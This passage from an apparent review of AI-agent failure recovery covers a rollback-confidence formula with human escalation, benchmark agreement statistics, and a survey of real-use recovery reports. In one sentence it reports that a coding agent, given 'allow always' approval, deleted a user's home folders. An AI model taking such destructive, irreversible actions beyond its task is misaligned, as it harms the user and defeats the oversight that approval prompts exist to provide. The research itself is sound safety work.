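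$$\text{rollback confidence} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1 - r)$$

where $B$ is the predicted damage to other services, $B_{\max}$ is the largest predicted damage among the repairs under consideration, and $r$ is how easily someone could undo the repair, from 0 to 1. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. Undoing a configuration change has an $r$ of 0.9, so it always passes. Restarting a service has an $r$ of only 0.1, so it passes only if its predicted damage is less than about 44% of the worst option's.

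| | Model acts directly | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks when a repair failed | 55% | 90% |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 35% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 seconds | 61.4 seconds |

GuardedAct does better on both recovery and damage, but it needs a person for about a third of its repairs. Recovery takes around a minute, so that person has very little time to think. Raising the passing score from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but it also cut recovery from 94% to 65% and raised the share of repairs sent to a person from 5% to 80%.

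The formula compares each repair with the worst option for the same incident, so a dangerous restart can pass if another option is far more dangerous. An absolute limit on predicted damage would prevent this.

### Agreement without success

Some benchmarks restart a failed run several times and try different repairs, such as retrying, checking the result or handing the task to another agent. Researchers then measure how often separate rounds pick the same repair as the best, and tend to treat high agreement as a good sign. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that agreement can be high even when the repairs almost always fail.

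Suppose one pair of repairs works 90% and 80% of the time, and another pair works 20% and 10% of the time. In a single round, the chances are:

| | 90% and 80% | 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better repair works | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Only the worse repair works | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Tie | 74% | 74% |

Researchers who record only the winner of each round cannot tell the two pairs apart, however many rounds they run. This is because turning every success into a failure and swapping the repairs converts one pair into the other without changing the difference between the two repairs' scores.

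The same thing happened in practice on twelve failed command-line tasks from RecoveryBench, an existing benchmark. Separate rounds with one GPT-5.6 model agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen repairs worked 1.4% of the time. Every agreement was a tie in which all the repairs had failed. More than half of the 864 attempts across three models broke down because the model did not follow the test's procedure, so the 1.4% is poor evidence of how well these models repair their work, but the results do show that rounds can agree often even when the repairs rarely work.

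Xu and colleagues recommend publishing three other measures alongside agreement: the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the chosen repair in fresh runs, and the average success rate of all the repairs. Researchers can calculate all of these from data they already have.

### Reports from real use

The largest collection of evidence from outside the laboratory is *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, November 2026), a survey of 50 agent systems. Hapuarachchi searched public sources for people using recovery features in real work and found 128 accounts. The agent's run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45. The other 10 were unclear.

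Checkpoints led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback did in one of 15. Some users could resume a session only after deleting old lock files by hand. The undo command in Aider, a coding agent, reversed a bad edit but also erased changes the user had not yet saved to the project's history. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

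Activity logs did better, with 7 full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because people could read what had happened and repair it themselves. Human approval stopped some runaway agents, but when one user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, chose "allow always" for a stuck installation, the agent then deleted their home folders.

Hapuarachchi warns that these counts are not a failure rate. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub, where "issues are filed when things break" and, as with incident databases, people seldom report successes. Each of the 27 checkpoint reports also concerns a different system, so a tool with a million users counts as much as one with a hundred.

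The survey's clearest finding, which does not depend on the number of complaints, is that none of the 38 systems in practical use offered compensating actions, such as refunds, to offset what an agent had done in outside services. Three research systems had tested such actions, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using those systems in real work. If an agent built on one of the 38 pays a bill twice, a person or a separate program has to arrange the refund.

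### From benchmarks to real use

Unlike the survey, benchmarks have a complete count of faults, but those faults are artificial. Agents may recover more often in real use, where a person can help and a company can choose services that accept keys. Li's results suggest that capable models often avoid duplicates when the software lets them check first.

Agents may also recover less often in real use, where problems pile up. UndoBench introduces only one fault per run. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) added problems in three stages to 120 simulated health-care cases, such as a hospital registration that runs into technical faults and staff shortages. None of the agents' plans depended on a person to complete the task at the first stage, but 54 did at the second and 88 at the third. The agents wrote plans rather than carrying them out, but the results suggest that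 agents will ask for the most help when staff are busiest.

UndoBench's 46.7% therefore may not hold for an office agent, and the survey does not show that rollback works once in 15 tries. The benchmarks are more reliable evidence of which protections work, because keys sharply reduced duplicates in both Li's study and UndoBench, even though the two used different models and simulated services.

For payments, a company could measure the real rate without waiting for complaints by listing every payment request that timed out in a given month, looking each one up in the payment company's ledger a week later, and counting those where the customer had paid twice or not at all. Dividing that count by the total number of timeouts gives the failure-to-rescue rate.
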